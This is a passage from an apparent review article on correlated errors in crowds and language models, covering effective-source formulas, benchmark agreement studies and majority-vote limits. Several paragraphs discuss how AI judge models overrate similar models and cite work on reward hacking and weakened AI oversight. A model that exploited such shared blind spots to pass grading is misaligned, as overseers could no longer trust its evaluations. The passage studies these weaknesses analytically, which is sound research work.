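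Nobre and Fontanari then drew thousands of random groups from the candy and strip guesses, with 10 to 60 guesses in each, and compared each group's diversity with the error of its mean. If diversity reliably reduced error, the correlation would be strongly negative. It stayed between −0.005 and 0.07 for the candies, and ranged from 0.28 in groups of 10 to −0.11 in groups of 60 for the strip. These correlations are weak, but every group came from a single pool of students, so the test cannot show what would happen if someone recruited people who approached the task differently.

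The candy guesses also show the effect of a shared bias. The means of larger groups clustered more tightly around 531, which was the wrong number. Groups of five had the best chance, 14 percent, of averaging within 5 percent of the right number, and one guess picked at random was more likely to come that close than the mean of 20 or more.

Reia and Fontanari used separate real forecasts instead of resampled ones. They took five decades of US nominal GDP predictions from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters, with about 37 economists per forecast. The crowd's error tended to be larger when forecasts were more spread out, with a correlation of 0.31 for the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for four quarters ahead. This is consistent with the theorem because individual error rises along with the spread.

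These correlations rule out the simple reading of the theorem, but they don't show that diversity is harmful. When Reia and Fontanari replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who had the same spread but unbiased, independent errors, the correlations were even higher, between 0.37 and 0.44. Some quarters are harder to predict, and both disagreement and error are larger in those quarters.

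Across 8,650 forecasts of ten indicators, the economists' mean forecast beat most of the individual forecasts 67 percent of the time and all of them less than 2 percent of the time. The mean of a simulated crowd almost always beat most of its individual forecasts. Real economists' forecasts do not scatter evenly around the truth, and averaging does not remove the error they share.

### Bias, variance and covariance

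A formula for the expected error of an average separates the diversity that helps from the diversity that doesn't. Treat each source's error as varying from question to question, with mean *b* (its bias) and variance *V*, and let the errors of any two sources have covariance *C*. The expected square of any random quantity is its squared mean plus its variance. The average of *n* errors has mean *b*. Its variance has the same form as that of the share of right votes in the previous section. It comes from adding up the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders, and dividing by *n*²:

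[*nV* + *n*(*n* − 1)*C*] ÷ *n*² = *V*/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*)*C*

The expected squared error of the average is therefore

*b*² + *V*/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*)*C*

*A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023) credits the formula to Ueda and Nakano, who published it in 1996. If the sources differ in bias, variance or covariance, the formula uses the averages of those quantities, as in *DICE* (2021). Adding sources shrinks only the variance term. The squared bias does not change, and the covariance term approaches *C*.

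The formula also explains why the argument over diversity is so hard to settle with data on spread. A single source has an expected squared error of *b*² + *V*. Subtracting the crowd's expected error leaves the expected diversity:

((*n* − 1)/*n*)(*V* − *C*)

Diversity can therefore rise because *V* goes up or because *C* goes down. With five sources, raising *V* by 10 and lowering *C* by 10 each increase diversity by 8, but the first raises the crowd's squared error by 2 and the second reduces it by 8. Someone who sees only the spread of the answers cannot tell whether the sources are noisier or less correlated.

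### The case for different sources

Page's argument is much stronger as a case for low covariance, and the slides give the covariance formula as well as the diversity prediction theorem. Their main example is the Netflix Prize, which offered a million dollars for improving the company's film recommendations by 10 percent. BellKor, a leading team, had 107 models. The best one achieved a 6.8 percent improvement, and a combination of them achieved 8.4 percent. Page explains the gain with the theorem, but the theorem guarantees only that the mean prediction beats the average model. For the combination to beat the best model, the models had to make different mistakes.

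Adding a less accurate source can improve an average more than adding a more accurate one if its errors are less correlated with the others. Suppose a forecaster has an error variance of 100 and can average forecasts with one of two colleagues, all of them unbiased. The first colleague also has an error variance of 100, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the forecaster's, so the average has an error variance of 90. The second has an error variance of 144, but their errors are uncorrelated with the forecaster's, so the average has an error variance of 61. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) analyze the general trade-off between accuracy and correlation in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* They find that a crowd gains most over its members when their judgments are as negatively correlated as possible, though its absolute accuracy still depends on how biased they are.

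People who try to be individually accurate may not produce such a crowd. *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* (Hong, Page and Riolo, 2012) simulates people who use a few of many possible clues to predict whether an outcome will be good or bad. Letting them copy more successful predictors made the majority less accurate. The majority was most accurate when people learned alone and those who were right split a fixed reward, so that being right earned more when others were wrong. That arrangement also produced the least accurate individuals. The model assumes that people who look at different clues have less correlated errors, so it demonstrates a mechanism without establishing how common it is.

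Language models provide similar evidence. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, accepts the critics' objections to the theorem and uses "diversity" to mean weakly correlated errors, not spread. Douven fitted a weighted combination of 15 models' probability estimates on prediction-market questions. The size of a model's weight had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and −0.08 with its individual accuracy ranking. With only 15 models, 0.48 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Douven also cites research finding that human groups with less correlated judgments were more accurate, even after allowing for their members' average accuracy.

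### The effective number of sources

The formula can be turned into a count. Write the covariance as *rV*, where *r* is the correlation between two sources' errors. The variance of the average is then *V*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. An average of *m* independent sources would have variance *V*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

*m* = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*r* and never passes it.

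| Correlation *r* | 5 sources | 20 sources | 1,000 sources | Ceiling, 1/*r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Five sources with a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than a thousand with a correlation of 0.3. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) called the upper bounds on the value of correlated sources "remarkably low". *Why Are Experts Correlated?* recounts how they derived the equivalent number, which is how many independent experts would leave the same uncertainty as a group of correlated ones. Leslie Kish had already given survey statisticians a version of this formula for samples in which people from the same household or district give similar answers.

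The earlier split of each error into a shared part and separate noise explains the ceiling. If the two are independent, the shared part accounts for a fraction *r* of the error variance. Averaging does not reduce this part, so its variance stays at *rV*, which equals the error variance of an average of 1/*r* independent sources. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses the same split for AI models that grade other models' answers.

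Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven model families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent sources. Five of them would have counted as about 1.96, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6.

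Negative correlations make the effective number of sources larger than the actual number. Five sources with a correlation of −0.1 are worth 8.3 independent ones. Large crowds cannot benefit much from this, because the average correlation among *n* sources of equal variance cannot fall below −1/(*n* − 1), which is about −0.001 for a thousand sources.

### What the effective number leaves out

If five bathroom scales all read 2 kg heavy but otherwise err independently, their errors have a correlation of zero and the scales count as five sources. Correlation measures how errors vary together around their means, so it does not capture a bias that is the same on every question. The *b*² term accounts for that bias in the full expected error, *b*² + *V*/*m*. A shared bias that changes from question to question does raise the correlation.

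No one can detect a shared error of either kind from the sources' answers alone. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary amount to the supposed truth and subtracting it from every source's error, which leaves all the answers unchanged. The guesses 108, 110 and 112 fit a true value of 110, which would make their average exactly right, as well as they fit a true value of 100, which would make it 10 too high. Deciding between the two takes an outside check, such as a measurement, or a further assumption about how the errors arise.

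A single value of *r* also does not show which sources are redundant. Suppose nine of ten sources are copies of each other and the tenth is independent. The average correlation over all 45 pairs is 0.8, which gives an effective number of 1.2. That is correct for a plain average, in which the copies have nine tenths of the weight, but counting the nine copies as one source would give the precision of two independent sources. If the variances are equal, the formula is exact for a plain average even when correlations differ, but a better-weighted average can be more precise. If the variances differ, Afrin and Shihab divide the average individual variance by the variance of the mean to get the effective number.

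Real panels have a milder version of this structure. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on automatic labelling for online shops, reports that a panel of 21 AI judges was worth about 2.6 independent votes. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. If those correlations held for any number of judges, an unlimited number from one family would be worth 1.9 independent votes, and one judge from each of an unlimited number of families would be worth 2.9.

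Kohli checked for uneven correlations by dividing the number of models by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. This eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in errors follows a single common pattern. When all correlations are equal, it equals 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, so the two methods agree. For the nine models, the check gave 2.16, close to the formula's 2.18.

Finally, the effective number describes averages and can mislead about majority votes, because it is based on the same average correlation that did not predict majority accuracy in the previous section. The advisers with deceptive questions were equivalent to at most 3.1 effective sources. The majority of three independent advisers with the same individual accuracy would have been correct 83 percent of the time, but the majority of the very large group was correct only 50 percent of the time. Kohli's results also show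 a mismatch between effective number and majority performance. Across three sets of language questions, the panel's effective number was 2.18, 2.35 and 2.48, while its majority beat the best single model by 0.2 percentage points on the first set and trailed it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the others.

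## How often different language models make the same mistake

Kohli's nine judges had correlated errors on one kind of question. Larger comparisons can use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Researchers often publish every model's answer to every benchmark question, so anyone can count how often two models are wrong together, but different ways of counting give different figures for the same pair.

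### Measuring shared mistakes

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 70 questions, only the first is right on 10, only the second is right on another 10, and both are wrong on the remaining 10. They choose the same wrong option on six of those remaining 10.

When both models are wrong, they agree 6 times out of 10, a rate of 60 percent. Two models that picked at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. This rate doesn't reflect how often both models are wrong, so a pair with one shared mistake in a thousand questions could still score 100 percent.

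The correlation of error vectors measures how much two models tend to get the same questions wrong, regardless of which wrong options they choose. For 100 questions, each model has a list (a vector) of 100 numbers, with 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. If each model gets 20 questions wrong, and 10 of those are the same, the correlation between the two lists is (0.10 − 0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.375. For numerical answers, the lists contain the size of each error instead.

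Chance-adjusted measures start from the overlap between two models and subtract what their accuracy alone would produce. Without this correction, good models would look alike simply by being right, as Barnett's two students did. The adjusted score is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

An older version, called error consistency, counts "both right" and "both wrong" as agreement. In the example, observed agreement is 0.80 and expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the score is again 0.375. The two measures give the same score whenever the models are equally accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) counts only identical answers as agreement. Observed agreement is then 0.76, expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 0.653, and the score is 0.31. A score of zero means the models agree as often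 as independent models with the same accuracy would.

The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options. It defines observed agreement as the chance that answers sampled from the two models' probabilities would match. If one model splits two options 49 to 51 and the other splits them 51 to 49, their top answers differ, but CAPA treats the models as nearly identical.

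### Agreement across hundreds of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied the first measure to two public leaderboards. The leaderboard on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions.

| Leaderboard | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers | Pairs above the random rate |
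|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% | 100% |
| HELM | 60% | 33.3% | 97.5% |

Some of the pairs with the most similar errors were related models, such as two of Meta's Llama models. But Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the HELM questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

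In a regression that held other factors constant, two models on Hugging Face agreed 6.6 percentage points more often if they had the same developer and 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture. On HELM, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy made a much larger difference. For two HELM models from different developers, the fitted agreement rate is 52 percent if both are one standard deviation less accurate than average and 74 percent if both are one standard deviation more accurate. The corresponding figures for Hugging Face are 39 and 45 percent.

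Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score how well 60 resumes fitted 30 job descriptions, and scored 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. For two typical models from different developers, the differences between their scores and the human scores had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because an unusually high or low human score shifts both models' apparent errors in the same direction.

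Shared mistakes distort the common practice of using one model to mark another's answers. Kim and colleagues simulated this by treating a judge model's own answers as the key. The judge then gives credit for any mistake it shares and withholds credit for any right answer it missed, so

judged accuracy − true accuracy = share of identical wrong answers − share that only the marked model gets right

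In the earlier example, this is 6 − 10 = −4, so a model that is 80 percent accurate scores 76. A weaker model correctly answers fewer of the questions the judge got wrong, so its score tends to be too high. The judges in the study generally overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

In the hiring simulation, each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20 percent got no interview, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, since all the employers had the same job description. The share was much higher when every employer used the same model.

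In a second simulation, each employer filled one job and applicants chose among their offers. Of the arrangements that used language models, a single shared model was worst for employers. The newest models from each developer were best, despite their correlated errors, because they were also the most accurate. Applicants who found work did better under a single model because anyone it rated highly had several offers to choose from.

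### More capable models, more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion about accuracy with a different measure, CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both of their benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects.

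In a separate test, nine judge models marked written answers from 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the answer key. On average, a judge's marks had a correlation of 0.84 with its similarity to the model it was marking. Part of this is because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained. One Qwen judge passed 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had been more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51 percent against the key compared with 41 percent for the Qwen model.

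Models also learned less from other models that made similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues trained smaller models on each task, then trained larger models on the labels the smaller ones produced. Average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The gains were largest on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes.

### Hard questions, tempting options and faulty keys

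Models could make the same mistakes because some questions are harder than others, even if nothing in their training connects them. If two models are each right 95 percent of the time on the easy half of a test and 65 percent on the hard half, their errors across the whole test have a correlation of 0.14 even if they err independently on each question. The correlation arises because both models do worse on the hard half, just as the nine voters' errors were correlated because they shared evidence. Goel and colleagues checked for this effect and found that CAPA was nearly constant across levels of difficulty, rising slightly on the hardest questions.

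When two models are both wrong, they agree more often if some wrong options are more tempting than others. If the three wrong options attract 70, 20 and 10 percent of mistaken answers, two independent models will agree on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54 percent of their joint mistakes, which is close to the HELM average. People can sometimes spot tempting options in advance. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark about the past, the wrong answers that question writers had marked as strongest misled the models about two thirds of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, often because one option was attractive.

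Which wrong answer a model picks can also depend on who wrote it. Some questions in *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a test of social reasoning, had one wrong option written by an expert and two written by a Qwen model. Each model-written option drew about 39 percent of the errors, and the expert's drew 22 percent. Qwen models and other models chose the model-written options at similar rates, so the difference seems to come from the options themselves rather than from any similarity between the Qwen models and the model that wrote them.

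A preference for certain answer letters could also produce matching mistakes. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the answer options for 24 models and found such a preference, but it came largely from one very small model.

Faulty answer keys are a more serious problem for the finding about accuracy. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found that all 37 models shared wrong answers on MMLU-Pro more often than random choice would explain. Bradley then examined the seven questions on which at least 36 models gave the same "wrong" answer. For six of them, the key was mistaken or more than one option was right.

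Even a few errors in a test's answer key can make accurate models seem to share mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong for 3 percent of the questions on a four-option test, and two models make independent mistakes, spread evenly over the wrong options. If each model is actually wrong half the time, they will give the same answer on 34 percent of the questions where the key marks both wrong. If each is actually wrong 10 percent of the time, that figure rises to 73 percent, because most of the questions where both are marked wrong are ones they answered correctly but the key has wrong. Key errors could therefore explain part of the rise in agreement with accuracy that Kim and colleagues found. Their regression does not separate this effect from a real increase in shared mistakes. They acknowledge that their measure also ignores question difficulty and the possibility that accurate models favour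 wrong answers that are nearly right.

These explanations have different implications for combining models' answers. If the answer key is wrong, the models were right and their agreement was good evidence. If the question is hard or a wrong option is tempting, the models are still unanimously wrong, and the cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Consulting people or documents might correct a mistake that comes from the models' training, but it might not help when the question is badly worded.

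### Newer models and stricter tests

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; first titled *How Independent are Large Language Models?*) tests 18 models from six families on 1,000 biology and psychology questions, controlling for both difficulty and tempting options. For each pair of models, a question's difficulty is the failure rate of the other 16. The first index estimates how likely each model in the pair is to fail at that difficulty, multiplies the two probabilities to get the expected rate of joint failure, and counts joint failures beyond that rate, with more weight on easy questions. The second index covers the questions both models missed. It uses the other models' wrong answers to estimate how tempting each option is, then counts matching wrong answers beyond the number this predicts.

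Both indices still showed significant dependence between models, both within and across families. This included dependence between newer models from competing developers, such as GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The indices also predicted which models a judge would be too lenient towards on other questions, with rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.52, while the plain correlation of errors did not predict this (0.06).

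Estimating the appeal of wrong options from other models' answers can make the correction remove too much or too little. A misconception that every model picked up from the web would look like the appeal of an option, so the correction would remove it. On an easy question that few other models miss, there are hardly any wrong answers from which to estimate appeal. The formula then treats the wrong options as almost equally tempting, so models' agreement on one that really is tempting can look like dependence between them.

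Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, running each question five times. They divided the number of identical wrong answers by the number of cases where at least one model was wrong, which would give 6/30 = 0.20 for the pair at the start of this section. They then adjusted for the pair's error rates and for how often the other models chose each wrong option. The adjusted score averages about 0.14, where zero is the level expected by chance. However, the adjustment uses error rates averaged over a whole benchmark, so models that merely fail on the same hard questions still score above zero.

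Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They used a file compressor to measure how similar the models' replies to unrelated open-ended prompts were, since two texts with similar patterns take less space when compressed together. The adjusted score was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity of meaning alone predicted almost nothing.

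| Study | Hard questions | Tempting wrong options | Faulty keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Goel and colleagues | Checked separately | No | No |
| Bradley | No | No | Checked for near-unanimous errors |
| Kuai and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Largely, through other models' answers |
| Tieman and Markou | No | Yes | Partly, through other models' answers |

Leading models do not all make the same mistakes. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 questions, although another group of models averaged 0.84 after controlling for difficulty.

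Some of the highest figures come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, which would make the three worth 1.2 independent sources. The paper contrasts this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. But forecasts of yes-or-no events share some error because the outcomes are uncertain, whoever makes the forecasts. If two strangers each give every coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads, their errors are perfectly correlated, because both miss by the same amount in the same direction on each toss. A fair comparison would need people and models to forecast the same events.

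### The "artificial hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 100 prompts that have no single right answer. They gave each model every prompt 50 times and report 25 models in detail. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 is identical. Replies from different models to the same prompt had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired replies, mostly to different prompts. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our".

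Random pairs are a weak comparison, because any two sensible replies to one prompt share a subject and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed replies from 43 of the original models. Replies that expressed different ideas in answer to the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the level of the least similar pairs of models in the original study. Between 20 and 32 percent of these different-idea pairs exceeded 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. In the original data, 61 percent of pairs of repeated replies by the same model exceeded it. The excess is evidence of real repetition within models, but it is a poor guide to how far different models resemble one another.

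Counting ideas gives clearer evidence. When asked for a metaphor about time, the original models compared it to a river in 90 percent of replies, and 15 newer models did so in 81 percent. It is unknown whether people would give more varied answers. The river is also among the oldest human metaphors for time, and when Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies, they suspected that language models had written most of them.

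These results mean that someone who asks several models for ideas may get the same one repeatedly. They do not measure correlated errors, because a popular metaphor is not a mistake.

### Why models resemble one another

Inherited parameters are the best-documented cause of shared errors. Developers can build a new model from parts of an old one, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* describes a way to detect this by comparing the models' internal activity. The test identified the parts of Llama 3.2-3B that came from Llama 3.1-8B, and layers that Mistral-7B shares with StripedHyena-7B. Inheritance probably explains some of the architecture effect in Kim and colleagues' regression, because many models on Hugging Face are adapted from other developers' models. It is less likely to explain similarity between models from rival companies that keep their parameters secret.

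Goel and colleagues made a small comparison that helps separate architecture from other causes of shared mistakes. Most language models use an architecture called the transformer, but the Falcon family also includes a model built on an alternative called Mamba. The table gives CAPA scores for models of similar size and accuracy, before and after instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and replies.

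| Pair | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Before tuning, the two Falcon models were the most alike despite their different architectures, which suggests that a developer's data and methods matter more than architecture. Tuning made every pair more alike, with the largest increase between transformers from different developers. In the larger sample, similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy among tuned models than among untuned ones. As an explanation, Goel and colleagues suggest that developers use similar instruction data. Neither result isolates the effect of preference training, in which models learn from ratings of their replies.

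Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of replies and compared them with the scores of reward models, which rate replies during preference training. The scores matched the judgments less well when people considered the replies about equally good. A reward model that strongly favours one of several equally good replies could push every model trained with it towards that reply, but they did not train any models to test this, so their evidence on preference training is indirect.

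Overlapping training data is an obvious possible reason that models make the same mistakes, but the evidence for it is mostly circumstantial. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 made unusual mistakes in Bradley's comparison, and Bradley suggests this is because it was trained on computer code. But one version of Llama 3 stood out even more, while closely related models did not, and no known difference in training data explains this.

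Training on another model's output could pass mistakes from one company's model to another's. Kuai and colleagues cite research showing that models trained this way keep recognisable traces of the models they learned from. They also found dependence between models of the same period, such as Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, which either borrowed output or similar training methods could explain. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to limit this effect, but a developer can also train on a rival's output. Measuring how much each cause contributes would require models that differ in only one respect, and most developers of leading models do not disclose how they build them.

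## When polling several models helps

Models that share mistakes can still be worth polling. A panel's majority answer can be more accurate than a typical member's but less accurate than the best member's, so whether polling helps depends partly on which member it is compared with. It also depends on what kinds of mistakes the models make.

### Nine judges

The most detailed case is Kohli's panel of nine models, which counted as about two independent sources. Each model read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The models also judged sentence pairs from a second collection and, in a third set, chose which of two hypotheses better explained some observations. Each item in these two sets also had a hundred human labels.

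Kohli estimated what independent errors would have produced by measuring how often each model confused one label with another, then simulating votes in which the models made those confusions independently. The last row of the table covers RewardBench, a further test in which the models picked the better of two replies.

| Task | Best single model | Majority of nine | Simulated independent models |
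|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Choosing a hypothesis | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better reply | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On the three language sets, the majority vote's accuracy was 8 to 22 points lower than predicted for models with independent errors. That prediction is higher than the 87.5 percent for the nine Condorcet voters who were each right 68 percent of the time, because with three labels the wrong votes can split between the two wrong labels, so the right label can win with only four of the nine votes.

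The majority vote did beat the typical model. On the first set, the nine models averaged 67.5 percent, and their majority vote scored 4.5 points higher. Finding the best model required the answer key, which someone using a panel on new questions doesn't have.

Unanimous agreement was informative, but much less so than it would have been if the models had erred independently. All nine models gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 pairs in the first set, and that label was correct for 90.9 percent of them. When at least one model disagreed, the majority label was correct 63.1 percent of the time. Independent models would almost never have all chosen the same wrong label, but these nine did so for 29 pairs.

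Question difficulty explains little of the shortfall. The simulation allowed for lower model accuracy on pairs that people disagreed about, and this accounted for 7 percent of the gap on the first set, or 13.5 percent with a finer scale of difficulty. However, that scale is based on human disagreement, so it would count a pair as easy if it was clear to people but hard for every model.

Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels hardly changed the results. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the accuracy of the majority vote to 69.2 percent. Using models from different companies did not solve the problem, since the two models in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different developers. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the majority vote's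 accuracy by 1.3 points.

### Is disagreeing with people an error?

Kohli also estimated an effective number for people, which was 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 on the three language sets, while the models' number never exceeded 2.5. The human and model figures aren't directly comparable. Kohli drew ten labels per item from the hundred collected, so no group of ten people took the whole test, and the same hundred labels determined the right answers. Noise also lowers correlation, so people who label an ambiguous pair almost at random look more independent without being more accurate.

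When people are divided, the majority label may not be the only reasonable answer. Suppose 60 percent of people choose one label, 30 percent a second and 10 percent a third. Scoring against the majority treats the second and third labels as equally wrong, although three times as many people chose the second. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) therefore compared the full distribution of labels from 32 models with that from people on the same three kinds of task.

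Their measure is the number of randomly chosen people whose labels would reproduce the human spread as well as the panel does. The expected squared distance between the labels of *m* people and the full human distribution is *J*/*m*, where *J* increases with disagreement among people. Dividing *J* by the panel's squared distance from that distribution gives the equivalent number of people. For the 32 models, this was 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4, while counting errors against the majority label gave 2.0, 2.2 and 2.0. Adding unlimited similar models would raise the human equivalents only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

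Some of the apparent shared error is therefore legitimate disagreement with the majority, but most of the redundancy remains. Ambiguity can't fully explain the redundancy in Kohli's data either, because the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent models on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

### Can a cleverer rule find the truth?

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested five ways of combining yes-or-no answers. They asked five open-weight models each question 25 times, which gave 125 answers per question. One rule took the majority answer, and another took the most confident one. Two more weighted the votes, one by stated confidence and the other by how popular each model expected its answer to be. The fifth was the "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy published in 2017.

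That rule is meant for questions on which most people are wrong but a minority knows better. Each person answers and also predicts how others will answer. The rule then picks the option that gets more votes than people predicted. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate it by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80 percent of people wrongly say yes and expect 95 percent to agree with them. The other 20 percent know that the capital is Harrisburg, but realise that most people will think of Philadelphia, so they predict 80 percent for yes. The average prediction for yes is

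0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92 percent

Only 80 percent actually say yes, so "no" is more popular than people expected, and the rule correctly picks it.

None of the five rules consistently beat a single answer across four benchmarks covering factual questions, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasting. On forecasting questions about events after the models' training, every rule did about as well as random guessing. Three of the benchmarks had 100 questions each and the expert one had 35, so the study could have missed gains of a few percentage points. Voting over repeated answers appeared to help one model on factual questions, where its accuracy rose from 74 to 80 percent.

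The surprisingly popular rule needs a minority that knows both the correct answer and the majority's mistake. Sampling one model repeatedly does not produce such a minority. If 20 of 25 answers are "yes" and five are "no", the five differ only through random sampling from the same parameters, so they don't reflect any special knowledge of why the others are wrong. Different models could in principle include an informed minority, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found little sign of one. The models were much better at predicting other models' answers than at judging what was true, and their stated confidence largely followed the expected consensus.

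On the expert questions, the rule was wrong so often that reversing its answers gave 80 percent accuracy. These questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers had kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong. Single answers from the five models were right 10 to 28 percent of the time, while random guessing would score 50 percent. Reversing each model's majority answer would have scored about 71 to 91 percent, so the success of the reversed rule reflects the choice of questions. An appendix to the paper reports large gains from the original rule on this benchmark, but its accuracy in the results for individual models is between 8 and 29 percent.

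Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, but some pairs of models agreed more often than chance would predict, with correlations of up to 0.35. Shared knowledge cannot explain this agreement, but a shared habit could, such as picking a letter that appears in the string. The experiment shows that some models share tendencies, but it does not measure how much those tendencies affect answers to real questions.

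### Repeated samples and scattered mistakes

Sampling one model repeatedly is the easiest way to build a panel, but it adds very little for yes-or-no judgments. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. They assumed that each vote depends on whether a hidden score passes a cutoff. The scores behind repeated votes by the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three samples barely improved the results.

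Open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6 on the same scale. If every member of a panel is right with probability *p* and the hidden scores have correlation *ρ*, the error rate of an ever larger majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.6, the limit is about 14 percent. That is an improvement on one model's 20 percent, but no number of similar models would bring it lower.

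Repeated sampling can work much better when a question has many possible answers. Developers often have a model solve a mathematics problem several times and keep the most common result, a method called self-consistency. Suppose a model gives the right number 30 percent of the time and each of fourteen wrong numbers 5 percent of the time. A single attempt usually fails, but the most common answer in 101 attempts is almost certain to be right. If one common mistake instead produces 40 percent of the attempts, the vote will usually choose that mistake. On a yes-or-no question, there is only one wrong answer, so voting makes a model that is right 30 percent of the time even less accurate.

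As more answers are sampled from a model, the accuracy of a vote among them approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is right. Voters who share evidence have a similar ceiling on their accuracy.

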